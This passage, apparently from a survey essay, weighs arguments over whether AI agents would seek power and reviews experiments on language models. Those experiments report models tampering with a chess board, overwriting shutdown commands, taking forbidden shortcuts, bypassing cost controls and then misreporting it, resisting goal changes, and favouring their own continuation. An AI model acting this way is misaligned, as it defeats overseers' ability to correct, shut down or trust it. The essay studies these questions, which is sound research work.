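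Suppose, for example, that Sia has two possible first steps, each leading to a choice among ten outcomes, and that her values for all twenty outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve. If the values are independent, she takes each first step half the time. Now suppose that improving her technology leads to large edits, while the other step leads to small ones. The outcomes of the small edits are so alike that her values for them have a correlation of 0.9, while her values for the outcomes of the large edits are still independent. She then starts by improving her technology about 82 per cent of the time. But if we compare any single plan that starts with the improvement to any single plan that doesn't, she is still equally likely to prefer either one.

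Gallow has proved an even split between complete plans, and the reader is right that this doesn't settle what Sia will do first. But the reader hasn't shown that most random agents would seek power. That conclusion requires a prior on which similar worlds have similar values, and an environment where improving technology takes few resources and reliably works.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

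Tarsney defends part of the idea that agents seek power and identifies where it stops being useful for prediction. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent who maximises expected utility, no position can be worth more than absolute power, since it lets her choose her favourite outcome. Nobody is likely to have such power in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

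The argument makes a strong prediction if future AI agents have a good chance of getting such power. Tarsney allows exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The prediction is much weaker in a world like ours, where many agents have comparable power. Even the most powerful people can't get close to controlling everything, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life.

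How much power an agent already has can greatly affect whether it is worth trying to seize absolute power. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and her values for them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Absolute power would let her choose any of the ten, which is worth 10/11 to her on average. If she tries to seize it and fails, she gets her worst outcome, which is worth 1/11 on average. If her alternative is an even draw among all ten outcomes, worth 1/2 on average, the attempt is worth more on average when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. But if she can already choose freely among five of the ten, which is worth 5/6 on average, the chance of success must be above about 91 per cent.

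In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can gain power without others losing any. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the order. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power at least partly reduces the power of others, but he leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

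Tarsney also points out that the exact probabilities may matter little to someone worried about catastrophe, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a fair reply to Gallow's point that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely", although Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is close to 50 per cent for an agent who would have to take large risks.

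### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

In his criticism, Thorstad distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what she would pursue. He also argues that the case for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue something, such as power, so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

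Thorstad argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't establish this claim, because it is about agents who keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Similarly, someone who wants to save the whales has a reason to put herself in a better position to do so, but that doesn't tell us how much power she would take or from whom. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects to theorems that assume almost nothing about an AI system's designers. He says these theorems show, at most, what might happen if the designers used no judgement.

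Defenders of the thesis now make more specific claims about what a superintelligence would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare convergent goals to fuel, which nearly all drivers need wherever they are going. They expect a superintelligence to prefer plans that are more likely to work. They also expect it to prefer plans that are fast, since less can go wrong in a week than in a century, and plans that give it direct control and leave other agents few decisions that matter.

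A preference for plans that are likely to work is different from the predictability claim. If an agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, the expected utility of a plan is its probability of success. A plan that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is excellent for her, even if success could come about through any of a million equally likely histories, which would give the plan a magnitude of only about 0.001. We can show that she prefers reliable plans without a prior over desires, but an observer still has to know her goal and her situation to say which plans are reliable.

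The preference for direct control is closer to the later-choice claim, except that another agent's decision isn't random like a coin toss. If people are likely to choose what Sia wants anyway, she gains little by choosing for them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people are unlikely to choose what a superintelligence wants. They imagine one that cares about many strange things, none of them best served by people living happily and freely. They also suppose that some of its preferences could never be fully satisfied, so more resources would always help. Both assumptions about its desires may be right, but they need support from evidence about how AI systems acquire goals, because instrumental rationality alone doesn't imply them.

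*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world needs many values to remain adaptable and balanced. This is a reasonable criticism of the story about a machine that only wants paperclips. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose imagined machine may care about millions of things, and against Gallow, whose desire functions can combine any number of values as long as the agent can trade them off.

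*The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) replies to Gallow more directly. Suppose an agent's goal takes time to achieve, and people can shut her down or change the goal. This possibility lowers her expected success, so, other things being equal, she would do better if people were less likely to intervene. Clark says this holds whatever the distribution over goals. The argument covers only agents who treat their goal as settled, whose goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who could intervene, and who don't expect those people to correct mistakes. An agent who is unsure of her goal may prefer to defer to them.

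Clark accepts that Gallow finds no general lean towards self-preservation, and that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Gallow's agent, Sia, may also prefer histories in which someone stops her early, and Clark leaves such agents out. To predict what an unknown agent will do, an observer therefore still needs a prior for how likely the argument is to cover her.

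### Do trained systems have random desires?

Thorstad argues that a trained system is unlikely to resemble an agent with random desires. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but his upbringing made that swap improbable, so it isn't luck that he is not a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to relabel his values so that he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

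This applies to the exchange argument too. An agent who prefers Later is exactly as probable as her relabelled counterpart only if the observer has no reason to expect some desires more than others. Someone who knows how a system was trained usually has such a reason.

Training may still leave some of a system's goals open. Clark describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who start from the set of goals compatible with an agent's training. They conclude that an agent who learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach falls between assuming that desires are random and assuming that they are known. The result is theoretical and assumes the agent learns a goal from this set.

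Simple systems have acquired goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad cites an agent trained to open chests with keys, which also came to treat collecting keys as a goal. In an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The goal was hardly random, since collecting keys had accompanied success during training. An observer who knew about the training could have guessed the agent's goals much better than one who drew desires from a bell curve.

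Thorstad thinks mistakes like this become less likely in more capable systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands the instruction better than a crude optimiser would, but an answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act.

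### Tests on language models

Experiments can look at models' actions instead of their answers. Researchers often measure power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). In one study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down. A later analysis suggested that ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown result.

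Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such ambiguity with seven realistic office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. They ran ten models on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

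The table gives the results for seven of the eight conditions, each with 210 runs. Some counts are calculated from the reported differences between conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
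| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models responded much more to whether the shortcut would help than to how important the task was supposed to be. When the shortcut was permitted, they chose it far more often if it was useful, which suggests they used it as a means to an end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in most of these runs the model had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users and caution that the actions alone don't confirm the convergence thesis.

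Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on what models report about themselves. In one run, Gemini Pro altered cost-saving controls that would have shut down a training job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. They don't take such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception.

Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. After correcting for errors in the automated scoring, they estimated that models sought power in between 0 and about 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they prompted models to seek power, they detected it every time, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. They found more pronounced problems elsewhere, including resistance to having goals changed.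 That resistance is at least consistent with the one item on Bostrom's list for which Gallow found support.

Models may also favour their own survival when they give up little by doing so. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a deployed system and a better candidate to replace it. Those given the role of the deployed system tended to favour themselves when the candidate was only slightly better, but less often as its advantage grew. Such a preference could affect close decisions but have little influence on others.

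None of these studies gives a model the choice in the opening tree, between picking an outcome later and leaving it to a random event, or compares a sure result with gambles of different magnitudes. In the office tasks, the researchers also gave the models a goal, so a model that took a forbidden shortcut when the official procedure was blocked was choosing between success and failure at a known task. Neither the later-choice claim nor the predictability claim implies how often a model would take such a shortcut.
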